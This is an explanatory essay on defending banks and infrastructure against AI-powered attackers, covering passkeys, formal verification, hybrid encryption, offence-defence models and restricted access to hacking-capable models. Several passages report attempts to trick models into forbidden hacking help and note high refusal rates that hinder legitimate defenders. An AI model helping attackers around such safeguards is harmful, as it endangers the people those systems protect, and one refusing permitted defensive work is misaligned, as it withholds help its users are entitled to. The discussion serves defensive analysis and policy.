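Every defence relies on something the attacker can't do. A one-time pad relies on the attacker not having the key, while a warning about suspicious emails relies on the recipient noticing something odd. Sorting defences by what they rely on gives a rough idea of which ones a superintelligence could defeat.

### Five kinds of assumption

| What the defence relies on | Example | What more intelligence gives the attacker |
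|---|---|---|
| Physics or proof | A one-time pad, or a record that the bank never kept | Nothing, if the conditions of the proof hold |
| A hard mathematical problem | AES or ML-KEM | Perhaps a shortcut, which a large safety margin may absorb |
| The absence of bugs | The software on the bank's server | More of the bugs that are there |
| A secret design | An unpublished cipher | The design, usually for good |
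| Human vigilance | A help desk clerk | Better lies, with no known limit |

The top row includes some simple defences. A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong PINs gives a thief a 0.03% chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN, however intelligent he is. But if Ana chose her birthday as her PIN, the bank is relying on the thief not thinking of it, so intelligence helps him.

AES relies on nobody finding a good enough shortcut. Cryptographers can't rule one out, but they can leave a margin of safety. Even if an attack on AES-128 cut the work by a factor of a million, the attacker with the fifty billion processors would still need about half a million years.

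Bugs are different because each one that the maintainers patch is gone, and a small program that rarely changes may run out of them.

A secret design is less reliable than a secret key. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. A bank can replace a stolen key in minutes, but not a design that it has built into a million devices. For decades, emergency services in many countries used radios whose designers kept the ciphers secret. In 2023, the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted the ciphers from a radio and found that one of them reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits. At five nanoseconds per guess, an attacker could try every possibility in about 21 seconds.

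Vigilance comes last because nobody can patch Ana, and nobody knows how good a lie can get.

Two cases seem to contradict this order. SIKE relied on a hard mathematical problem, yet two researchers used a 1997 theorem to break it in under an hour on a single ordinary computer, according to Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm*. The volunteer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code relied only on vigilance and succeeded. But the order describes how each defence is likely to change as attackers improve, not which will fail next. A better liar would have had a better chance of persuading the volunteer, but no amount of skill improves the odds of guessing a random key. Mathematical defences can also fail suddenly and completely, and a young scheme like SIKE is more likely to do so than one that people have attacked for decades.

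Engineers can often move a protection up the table, so that it relies on something that intelligence affects less.

### Passkeys

A user who types a password into a fake website gives it to the attacker, so the password's safety depends on the user spotting the fake. A passkey avoids this problem by using a digital signature that works only on the real site.

1. When Ana sets up the passkey, her phone creates a key pair for her bank's web address. The phone keeps the private key, and the bank gets the public one.
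2. Each time she logs in, the bank sends a challenge, which is a long random number that it never reuses.
3. Her browser passes on the address of the site she is actually visiting, and the phone looks for a passkey that belongs to that address.
4. She unlocks the phone, which signs the challenge together with the address.
5. The bank checks the signature, the challenge and the address.

Suppose a thief builds a perfect copy of the bank's site at a slightly different address and persuades Ana to try to log in there. Her phone has no passkey for that address, so it signs nothing. He can't talk her into reading out the private key, because she has never seen it. An old signature is useless to him too, since the bank's next challenge will be different.

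In 2022, fraudsters sent text messages to at least 76 Cloudflare employees, directing them to a fake login page. Cloudflare reported that three of them entered their passwords. The fraudsters still couldn't get in, because Cloudflare also required a physical security key that works like a passkey. The communications company Twilio, which received similar messages at about the same time, lost customer data.

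Attackers can get around passkeys. The thief can phone the help desk, claim to be Ana with a new phone, and ask to register it, so her account is only as safe as the clerk's judgement. If the bank still accepts passwords as a fallback, the thief can use the fake site to tell her that passkeys aren't working and ask for her password. A malicious program on her phone can alter her payments after she logs in. A passkey also doesn't protect Ana if a swindler persuades her to send the money herself.

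### Formal verification

Formal verification is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes the first proof. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, a tiny fraction of the size of Linux. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse, and it exposed 144 bugs that testing had missed.

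This proof shows that the C code does only what the specification allows, which excludes errors like the overlong payment reference. Later proofs, for certain processors and configurations, show that the compiled program matches the C code and that the specification prevents one program from reading or changing another's memory unless the system's designer has permitted it. An attacker who takes over a badly written app on such a system should be stuck inside it. When DARPA tried this on an unmanned helicopter, its testers started with full control of one compartment of the helicopter's computer and couldn't get from there to the flight controls.

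The proofs assume that the processor behaves as documented and that the code that starts the machine is correct. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that no proof about a kernel's code could have ruled out. They let one program read another's memory.

A specification can also leave out something important. Researchers had proved that the method phones use to agree on a key with a Wi-Fi router was secure. Their proof was correct, but it didn't cover when the phone starts using the key. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef showed that an attacker could make a phone install the same key again and restart its encryption from the beginning, which has much the same effect as reusing a one-time pad.

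A superintelligence would presumably look for whatever the specification left out. Verification still helps a great deal, because people can examine a short list of assumptions much more thoroughly than millions of lines of code.

### Memory-safe languages

Full verification takes too much work for most software, but programmers can exclude one class of bug with much less. The overlong payment reference is dangerous because C lets a program write past the end of the memory it has set aside. In a memory-safe language such as Rust or Java, the program stops instead. The attacker might still crash the program, but he can't use the overlong reference to give himself staff access.

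Microsoft estimated in 2019 that memory errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year. In *Rust in Android* (2025), Google reported that their share of Android's vulnerabilities had fallen from 76% in 2019 to below 20%, as its programmers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, compared with roughly 1,000 in every million lines of its C and C++. The Rust code is newer, so fewer people have searched it, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

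Google has mostly left its old code alone, reasoning that most flaws are in new code because people have already found many of those in the old code. This reasoning is less reassuring now that AI keeps finding flaws in old code that earlier searches missed. Rewriting all the old code would take many years, though AI could speed this up.

Memory safety also doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. A website written in a memory-safe language can still show one customer another customer's statements.

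### Hybrid encryption

When Ana's phone connects to the bank, it can run two key agreements side by side, ML-KEM and an older one that uses elliptic curves. Each gives the phone and the bank a shared secret. Both sides then mix the two secrets into a single key for AES.

One unbroken scheme is enough to keep the key secret. In a simplified version, suppose the older scheme produces 10 and ML-KEM produces 01. The phone combines them bit by bit, as with the one-time pad, so the key is 11. An attacker who has broken the older scheme knows the 10, but ML-KEM's secret could be any of four values, each giving a different key, so he still doesn't know the key. Real protocols mix the secrets with a function similar to a hash, because attackers can tamper with messages as well as read them.

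*Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) describes hybrids as schemes in which "the security rests on the strongest" algorithm. For example, Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on some real connections in 2019, but only in combination with an elliptic-curve scheme. When SIKE was broken three years later, anyone who had recorded those connections still had to break the elliptic-curve scheme to read them.

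The older scheme adds only 32 bytes in each direction, while ML-KEM adds over a thousand. The cr.yp.to blog calls keeping it a "low-cost mitigation" and criticises people who want to drop it for avoiding discussion of the risk of errors in the new software. Opponents argue that two schemes need more code than one, and that everyone will eventually have to remove the older scheme in a second migration. For a bank that worries about a superintelligence, the extra protection seems well worth the additional code and later migration.

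A hybrid is much less useful if the same advance breaks both halves. If each scheme has a 5% chance of failing in the next twenty years and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If one breakthrough would defeat both, that chance could be as high as 5%. An attacker who is very good at exploiting algebraic structure might threaten elliptic curves and lattices together. Ana and her bank could guard against this by also mixing in a secret exchanged at her branch, which wouldn't depend on public-key mathematics. No hybrid would help against a bug like Heartbleed, which could leak both secrets from the server's memory.

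### Replacing a scheme that fails

Crypto-agility is the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms quickly and, as MeriTalk describes it, without rebuilding the systems that rely on them. An organization first has to know where it uses cryptography, and the work can take years because many applications and devices come with their own cryptography.

Cryptographic agility helps only once defenders know they have a problem. If a superintelligence found a shortcut and used it quietly, they would have no reason to switch algorithms. A hybrid scheme can protect people in the meantime, and so can finding the shortcut first. The MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan argues in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that those with the best AI models should try to break cryptography, because nothing else would make us trust it more.

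Agility can also introduce a weakness, since an attacker may be able to make a system use the weakest scheme it still accepts. In 2015, researchers used an attack called Logjam to force some web connections to use deliberately weak keys, a relic of 1990s American export rules. Defenders therefore have to switch off old schemes as well as add new ones.

On 30 November 2026, after the lattice results, CIRG recommended a combination of these measures, starting with advice that organizations keep moving to post-quantum schemes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that CIRG also recommended hybrids of schemes from different branches of mathematics, systems that make schemes easy to replace, and the "highest security level each application can support". A higher security level makes sense because the new lattice attack needs much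 more computation with each added block. CIRG also wants NIST to prioritize standardizing more varied designs, so that organizations have something to switch to.

Two days later, the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. A US official said the warning was not about Anthropic's lattice papers (Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). The NSA called the threat "significant" but didn't name the affected schemes, and said in a joint statement with two other US bodies that the threat wasn't "immediate and widespread" (CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). Several cryptographers suspected that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was affected.

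Google and Mozilla then announced that their browsers would move away from P-256. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, from 15 March 2027 Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on a certification authority (a body that vouches for websites' identities) with a P-256 key. Reuters' *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said none of this suggests the browser makers believe anyone can break P-256 in practice today.

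The change should be fairly easy for most websites. About a quarter of the certificates that Chrome trusts depend on an affected authority, but more than 99% of these will expire before the deadline, according to El Destape's *El cambio de seguridad de Chrome que podría mostrar alertas*. Certificates now last at most 200 days, so their owners are used to replacing them. Passkeys will be harder to replace. Most also sign with P-256, and if that curve were broken, people like Ana would have to register new ones, probably through the same recovery procedures that a thief would try to exploit.

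### How far the move has got

Tom's Hardware reports that by December 2026, 73% of people's browser connections to Cloudflare used post-quantum key agreement, up from just over half in April. Cloudflare passes traffic between visitors and a website's own machine, called the origin server, and only 18% of origin servers supported post-quantum key agreement. Ana's messages to her bank could therefore have post-quantum protection only as far as Cloudflare.

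These figures cover the secrecy of connections, not proof of identity. IT-Administrator's *Cloudflare und Chrome drücken beim Quantenschutz aufs Gas* explains that Cloudflare started with secrecy because of the "harvest now, decrypt later" problem. Post-quantum signatures are large, so browser makers and Cloudflare plan to use a new kind of certificate that lets a browser check a short proof that the website is in a trusted register.

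Governments have set slower timetables. The British plan gives organizations until 2028 to find out what they need to replace, until 2031 to move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography, and until 2035 to finish, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. American federal agencies must move key agreement in their most valuable systems by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031.

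### Checks that don't depend on spotting a lie

Companies usually counter deception with awareness training, which achieves little on its own. Ho and colleagues tested it on more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Over eight months and ten simulated phishing campaigns, trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained employees. Most trained employees spent a minute or less on the training page. Warnings had a much larger effect in the ViKing experiment, but those participants had just heard a warning about exactly the kind of call they were about to get.

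A better approach is a procedure that works even when the target believes the lie. If a caller claims to be from Ana's bank, she can hang up and call the number on her card, even if she believes him. To defeat this check, he would have to take over the phone line or change the number she relies on, which are technical problems. A question that only the real person should be able to answer is a weaker check. In 2024, a Ferrari executive exposed a fake chief executive by asking which book the real one had recently recommended, but an AI that had read the two men's messages might have known the answer.

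Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before a large payment goes out. If a fraudster has an independent 30% chance of fooling each employee, he fools both 9% of the time. If the second employee approves 80% of the fraudulent requests that the first has approved, that rises to 24%. The fraudsters who robbed Arup faked an entire meeting, so a second approver on the same call might also have been fooled. The second approver should therefore check the request by a different route. Even then, an attacker who could fool anyone 90% of the time would get past two independent approvers 81% of the time, so this defence weakens as attackers become more persuasive.

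Delaying a payment gives the victim time to talk to someone else and the bank time to investigate. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The extra time is more likely to stop a thief who relies on panic than one who has spent weeks becoming the victim's friend.

All these procedures are weakest when employees can make exceptions. A skilled liar will explain why there is no time to call back, or why the second approver mustn't know. The procedures work much better if the payment system enforces them, because then a deceived employee can't waive them.

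### Official advice, and why people ignore it

In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) called the warning unprecedented.

The NCSC was more specific in December, after the Zero Energy test. Infosecurity Magazine lists seven steps:

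- Take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there.
- Know what is connected and who owns it.
- Deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days.
- Watch continuously for intruders and respond quickly.
- Be able to isolate and recover a compromised system while essential services keep running.
- Take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them properly.
- Use passkeys, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and practise for incidents.

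Disconnecting systems and keeping backups out of reach would hold up better against a more intelligent attacker than fast patching or monitoring. Fast patching does nothing about a flaw that only the attacker knows, and monitoring depends on the intruder making a recognizable mistake. Disconnecting a system removes a way in regardless of what flaws the system has, and an attacker can't destroy a backup it can't reach.

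None of this is new, as Haigh acknowledged, and many organizations have ignored it for years, so another warning seems unlikely to change what they do. In April the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, was still complaining about failures to patch and to replace old systems (ITPro's *A 'perfect storm'*). The agency's annual review in November found that most successful attacks still exploit known vulnerabilities, weak credentials and social engineering, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

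Haigh replies that the tools already exist and "what is new is the urgency". This is reasonable but incomplete. Neglecting those tools was less risky when attackers had too little time to try every organization, and AI removes that protection. Most attackers will also keep using the easiest route. In Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026), Cloudflare's Sharon Goldberg asks why they would use a quantum computer while employees still click on malicious links. Following the old advice therefore blocks much of what attackers do, even if a superintelligence could find a cleverer attack.

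But urgency alone may not persuade a hospital to pay for replacing machines that still work. Cloudflare's figures suggest that automatic updates are more reliable. A few companies update most of the world's browsers this way, so nearly three quarters of browser connections now have post-quantum protection, mostly without users having done anything. Owners have to upgrade origin servers themselves, and fewer than one in five of those servers supports post-quantum protection.

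## Whether attackers or defenders gain more, and who should have the models

The same model can help a bank or a thief find a flaw in the bank's security. If both use it, the bank could end up safer or less safe. Which outcome is more likely affects how widely AI companies should share their most capable models.

The offence-defence balance compares how hard it is to attack with how hard it is to defend. One way to measure it is to ask how much more a thief must spend to keep the same chance of breaking into a bank when the bank spends an extra dollar on security. If the thief must spend more than a dollar, the balance favours defence. A new tool can favour attackers in the short run, while old flaws remain unfixed, and defenders in the long run, after they have used it to remove those flaws. People who disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders are often thinking of different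 periods.

### Advantages on each side

The bank's programmers can read parts of the code that a thief never sees, they know what it is meant to do, and they can search it before release, when a flaw can't yet hurt anyone. Once they have installed a fix, no thief can use that flaw. These advantages are why Anthropic, like Schneier, expects AI to make software much safer in the long run.

The thief needs only one flaw, while the programmers have to deal with all of them. He can also attack before the bank installs a patch. The patch may even help him, since comparing the old and new versions of a program can reveal what the programmers fixed.

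Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI often favours attackers. Their main example in computing is critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, where software can go unpatched for years or decades. Sometimes the operator can't interrupt the service to install a patch, the developer has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. They make an exception for software that gets frequent updates, such as Chrome. Their argument is therefore mostly about how quickly owners can fix their systems, and is compatible with optimism about new software.

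The help desk clerk has none of the programmers' advantages, since teaching her to recognize one lie doesn't protect any other clerk.

### A model with 100 flaws

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The defender removes each one with probability d, and the attacker finds each one with probability a. The attacker can use a flaw only if he finds it and the defender hasn't removed it, which has a probability of a × (1 − d). If all of this is independent, the chance that he has at least one usable flaw is

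1 − (1 − a × (1 − d))^100.

| Defender removes | Attacker finds | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 39% |
| 95% | 80% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 80% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 100% | 10% |

An attacker who goes from finding 10% of the flaws to finding 80% is almost certain to succeed if the defender doesn't improve. If the defender then removes 99.9% of them, the attacker is worse off than at the start.

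The last row shows why defenders could win in the long run. An attacker can use only the flaws that remain, so even a superintelligence that found all of them would succeed only about 10% of the time against the defender in that row. But the size of the program also matters. If it had 10,000 flaws, a defender who removed 99.9% of them would leave about ten, and an attacker who could find 80% of the flaws would almost always have one to use.

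Suppose both sides have the same tool, and each finds any given flaw with probability p. When p is 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of having a usable flaw. At 50%, he almost always has one. At 99%, the chance falls back to 63%, and at 99.9% it is about 10%. Improvements that both sides share therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this general pattern in 2019 and called it offensive-then-defensive scaling.

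The independence assumption implies that a flaw the bank missed is as easy for the thief to find as any other. If both use the same model, he will mostly find flaws that the bank has already fixed, so his real chance of finding one it missed is lower. If he has a better model, he may find the kind of flaw that the bank's model overlooks, as GPT-6 Cyber found flaws in Firefox that earlier models had missed. So it matters a great deal who gets the better model first.

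This also assumes that repairs are spread evenly across banks. Removing 95% of flaws on average could mean that 95 banks out of 100 fix everything and five fix nothing. A thief who finds 10% of the flaws would then get into those five almost every time and never get into the others. His average chance across all 100 banks would be only about 5%, but better tools for defenders wouldn't protect the five banks' customers unless those banks used the tools.

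Finally, removing a flaw means finding it, writing a patch and installing the patch. If the bank finds 99.9% of its flaws but installs only 95% of the patches, a thief who finds 80% of the flaws is back to a 98% chance of success.

### Repairs take longer than searches

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. By 22 May, it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). For flaws of every severity, Anthropic's dashboard listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, as quoted by a contributor to the security site Openwall (2026).

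Anthropic gave several reasons for the low numbers. By convention, maintainers get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Anthropic may also have missed patches that were released without an announcement. It acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. It says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out the slow cases if it covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched.

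A later check suggests that the early date was not the main reason. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after the project began. By then the 90 days had run out, or nearly so, for all 1,596 flaws, and Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings. The ledger listed 2,736 of them and marked 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed. Garrity, whose employer sells data about vulnerabilities, couldn't reconcile the two numbers. Even 421 is only about 15% of the findings in the ledger.

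The quality of the reports is part of the problem. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, of which one was real, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. An overloaded maintainer has to read all five reports to find the real vulnerability.

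Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but without them outsiders can't tell whether those flaws are dangerous or trivial.

Organizations that repair their own code do much better. Anthropic reports that business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Owning the code gives defenders an advantage, but they need staff to make use of it.

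Once a patch is released, someone still has to install it. Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disrupt hospitals across England, because many of their computers still lacked the fix. AI may lengthen these delays before it shortens them. According to Anthropic, a recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. A hospital that tests every patch before installing it could easily fall further behind.

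### How companies and governments restrict access

Anthropic said in May that it had limited Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models without the outer filters that screen requests about hacking. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security work, including writing exploits.

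OpenAI tested how often its models, at different levels of access, would carry out advanced requests such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 1.5% of the time with its usual filters and 2.0% in Daybreak Blue, because it had learned in training to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, in Daybreak Red, did so 95% of the time. Daybreak Blue customers can therefore look for flaws but will usually get no help in proving that an attacker could exploit one. To get access, customers have to verify their identity, accept monitoring and attest that their work is authorized.

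OpenAI's Critical rating also determines how it handles a model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that by 7 August the company could no longer rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, so it paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, Astra became the first model to get the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Astra had built a complete attack that ran commands on a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. It also got a perfect score on a test of writing exploits, but OpenAI feared that the model had seen the answers in training, so the company made a new test from 20 more recent flaws.

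The rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, because a model can also do harm inside the company. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and restricts those that look risky, which it can do only because the model runs on computers OpenAI controls.

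Governments have started to take part. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where government and industry can collect reports of flaws, decide which are urgent and coordinate repairs. Anyone can submit a report, even anonymously, through a website that Carnegie Mellon University helps run (Mondaq, *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*).

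Gold Eagle mainly coordinates work on vulnerabilities and doesn't direct companies to fix them. At its launch, the government hadn't said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The second omission is serious, because a list of unrepaired flaws in American infrastructure would be very useful to a spy who stole it. Gold Eagle could still help overloaded maintainers if it filtered out duplicate and mistaken reports.

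### How much time restriction buys

The case for restricting access is that it gives defenders a head start. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that society should spread a technology widely if it mainly helps defenders, but not if it mainly helps attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Hacking models seem to move between these categories over time. If they help attackers first and defenders later, it makes sense to delay general access so that defenders can get through the dangerous period before everyone has the models.

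How long the head start lasts depends on how soon somebody releases an equally capable model without restrictions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and estimated that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated company network The Last Ones, it matched one from nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

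AISI used only a few simulated networks, so the longer figure is less certain, and more effort might have got better results from the open models. The estimate compares them with closed models released before Mythos Preview, and AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will catch up with later jumps in ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the Chinese company Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks for more safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. That delay is much shorter than the time repairs take.

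Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them or monitor the copies that people run on their own computers. The models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a long attempt at one of its networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they roughly matched.

A gap of four months leaves little time for the usual process of reporting flaws. If maintainers patch a flaw 80 days after its discovery, the finder normally waits about 45 more days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. The total is 125 days, or just over four months. Many of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger took longer than that.

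On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter, published by OpenAI as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes this window as a matter of months. The companies ask every organization to treat security almost as urgently as an attack in progress, and governments to pay for the defence of hospitals and water utilities that can't afford it. Several signatories sell the AI tools they want defenders to use, so they stand to gain from the alarm. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, also concluded that defenders have only a short time to prepare.

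### Who loses from restriction

Restricting access to the models keeps out many of the defenders it is supposed to help. About 50 organizations had access to Mythos Preview in May, and a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a software library was unlikely to be included. Defenders who use ordinary models are hindered by safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many have had high refusal rates, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately wants. Criminals can avoid these safeguards by using an open-weight model.

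OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidize access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, according to International Business Times Australia. This should help them find flaws. But the Glasswing figures suggest that there is a greater shortage of people who can check reports, write patches and install them, and access to a model only partly makes up for that.

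Restricting access to the models also concentrates power in a few companies. They decide who may protect themselves with the best tools, and they learn about thousands of flaws before anyone else. In May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported to the maintainers. A thief who broke into its computers might have got all of them. And if only a company's chosen partners can use a model, independent researchers can't easily check the company's claims about it.

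A short, tiered restriction still seems better than immediate release. Maintainers of the most widely used software can fix flaws for everyone, so giving them early access does far more good than giving it to a random member of the public. The argument for restriction gets weaker with every month that the flaws stay unfixed, and it mostly disappears once an open model can do the same things, because the restriction then hinders only people who obey the rules. Paying more maintainers during the head start might therefore achieve more than making it longer.

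### If a model breaks a cipher that people use

A laboratory that finds a flaw in Firefox can tell Mozilla, which can send a patch to most of its users within days. No single organization can do the same for a flawed cipher, because thousands of companies may have built it into their products.

HAWK was an easy case because nobody relied on it yet. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that Anthropic told the designers and coordinated with NIST, the US government and industry before publishing. It adds that cryptography has no equivalent of Gold Eagle, and that the hard question is what to do about a flaw in a cipher already in use.

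Two older cases show how much depends on how quickly a flawed system can be replaced. In 2008, researchers used the weakness in MD5 to forge a certificate that could have let them impersonate any secure website. They warned browser makers in confidence, then announced the result but held back part of the method for months. The company that had issued the certificate stopped using MD5 within hours. Midnight Blue kept quiet about the weak ciphers in emergency radios for more than a year and a half, because police forces and manufacturers couldn't replace the radios quickly.

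Keeping a break secret for a long time is more dangerous if others can use AI to find it too. The attack on HAWK cost about $100,000 in computing, which many governments and criminal groups could afford. If there is a 5% chance each month that somebody else finds the same break, the chance that only the laboratory knows about it falls to 74% after six months and 29% after two years. Replacing a widely used cipher could easily take more than two years.

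Telling governments first is also risky. The flaw behind WannaCry became public because the NSA had kept it for its own use and then lost control of it. A break in a major cipher would be far more valuable to a spy agency, which might want to delay the repair. If a laboratory told only its own government, that government could read everyone else's messages, but telling every government would give the break to some of the most capable attackers in the world.

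The first people to hear that a cipher is broken should probably be a few cryptographers who can check the result, followed by the standards body and the companies that make the main browsers and operating systems. Those organizations can replace the cipher for billions of people, and they have less to gain from leaving it broken. Including people from several countries would make it harder for one government to suppress the news.

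The laboratory can also publish the warning before the method. It could prove that the break is real by recovering a key that independent cryptographers generated as a challenge. Attackers would then know that a break exists, which might encourage them to look for it. The warning therefore has to be specific enough to help defenders at least as much as it helps attackers. The NSA's vague warning in December left cryptographers guessing. Naming the scheme and its replacement would have given defenders more to act on.

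How long to wait before giving the warning depends on what the cipher does. If the break lets an attacker forge signatures, a quiet delay can be worthwhile, because browser makers can stop accepting the old signatures before anyone learns how to forge them. If it lets him read encrypted messages, every day of silence adds to the recorded messages he can decrypt later. In that case the laboratory should tell people to switch as soon as it has confirmed the result and a safe replacement exists, even if it keeps the method secret for much longer.
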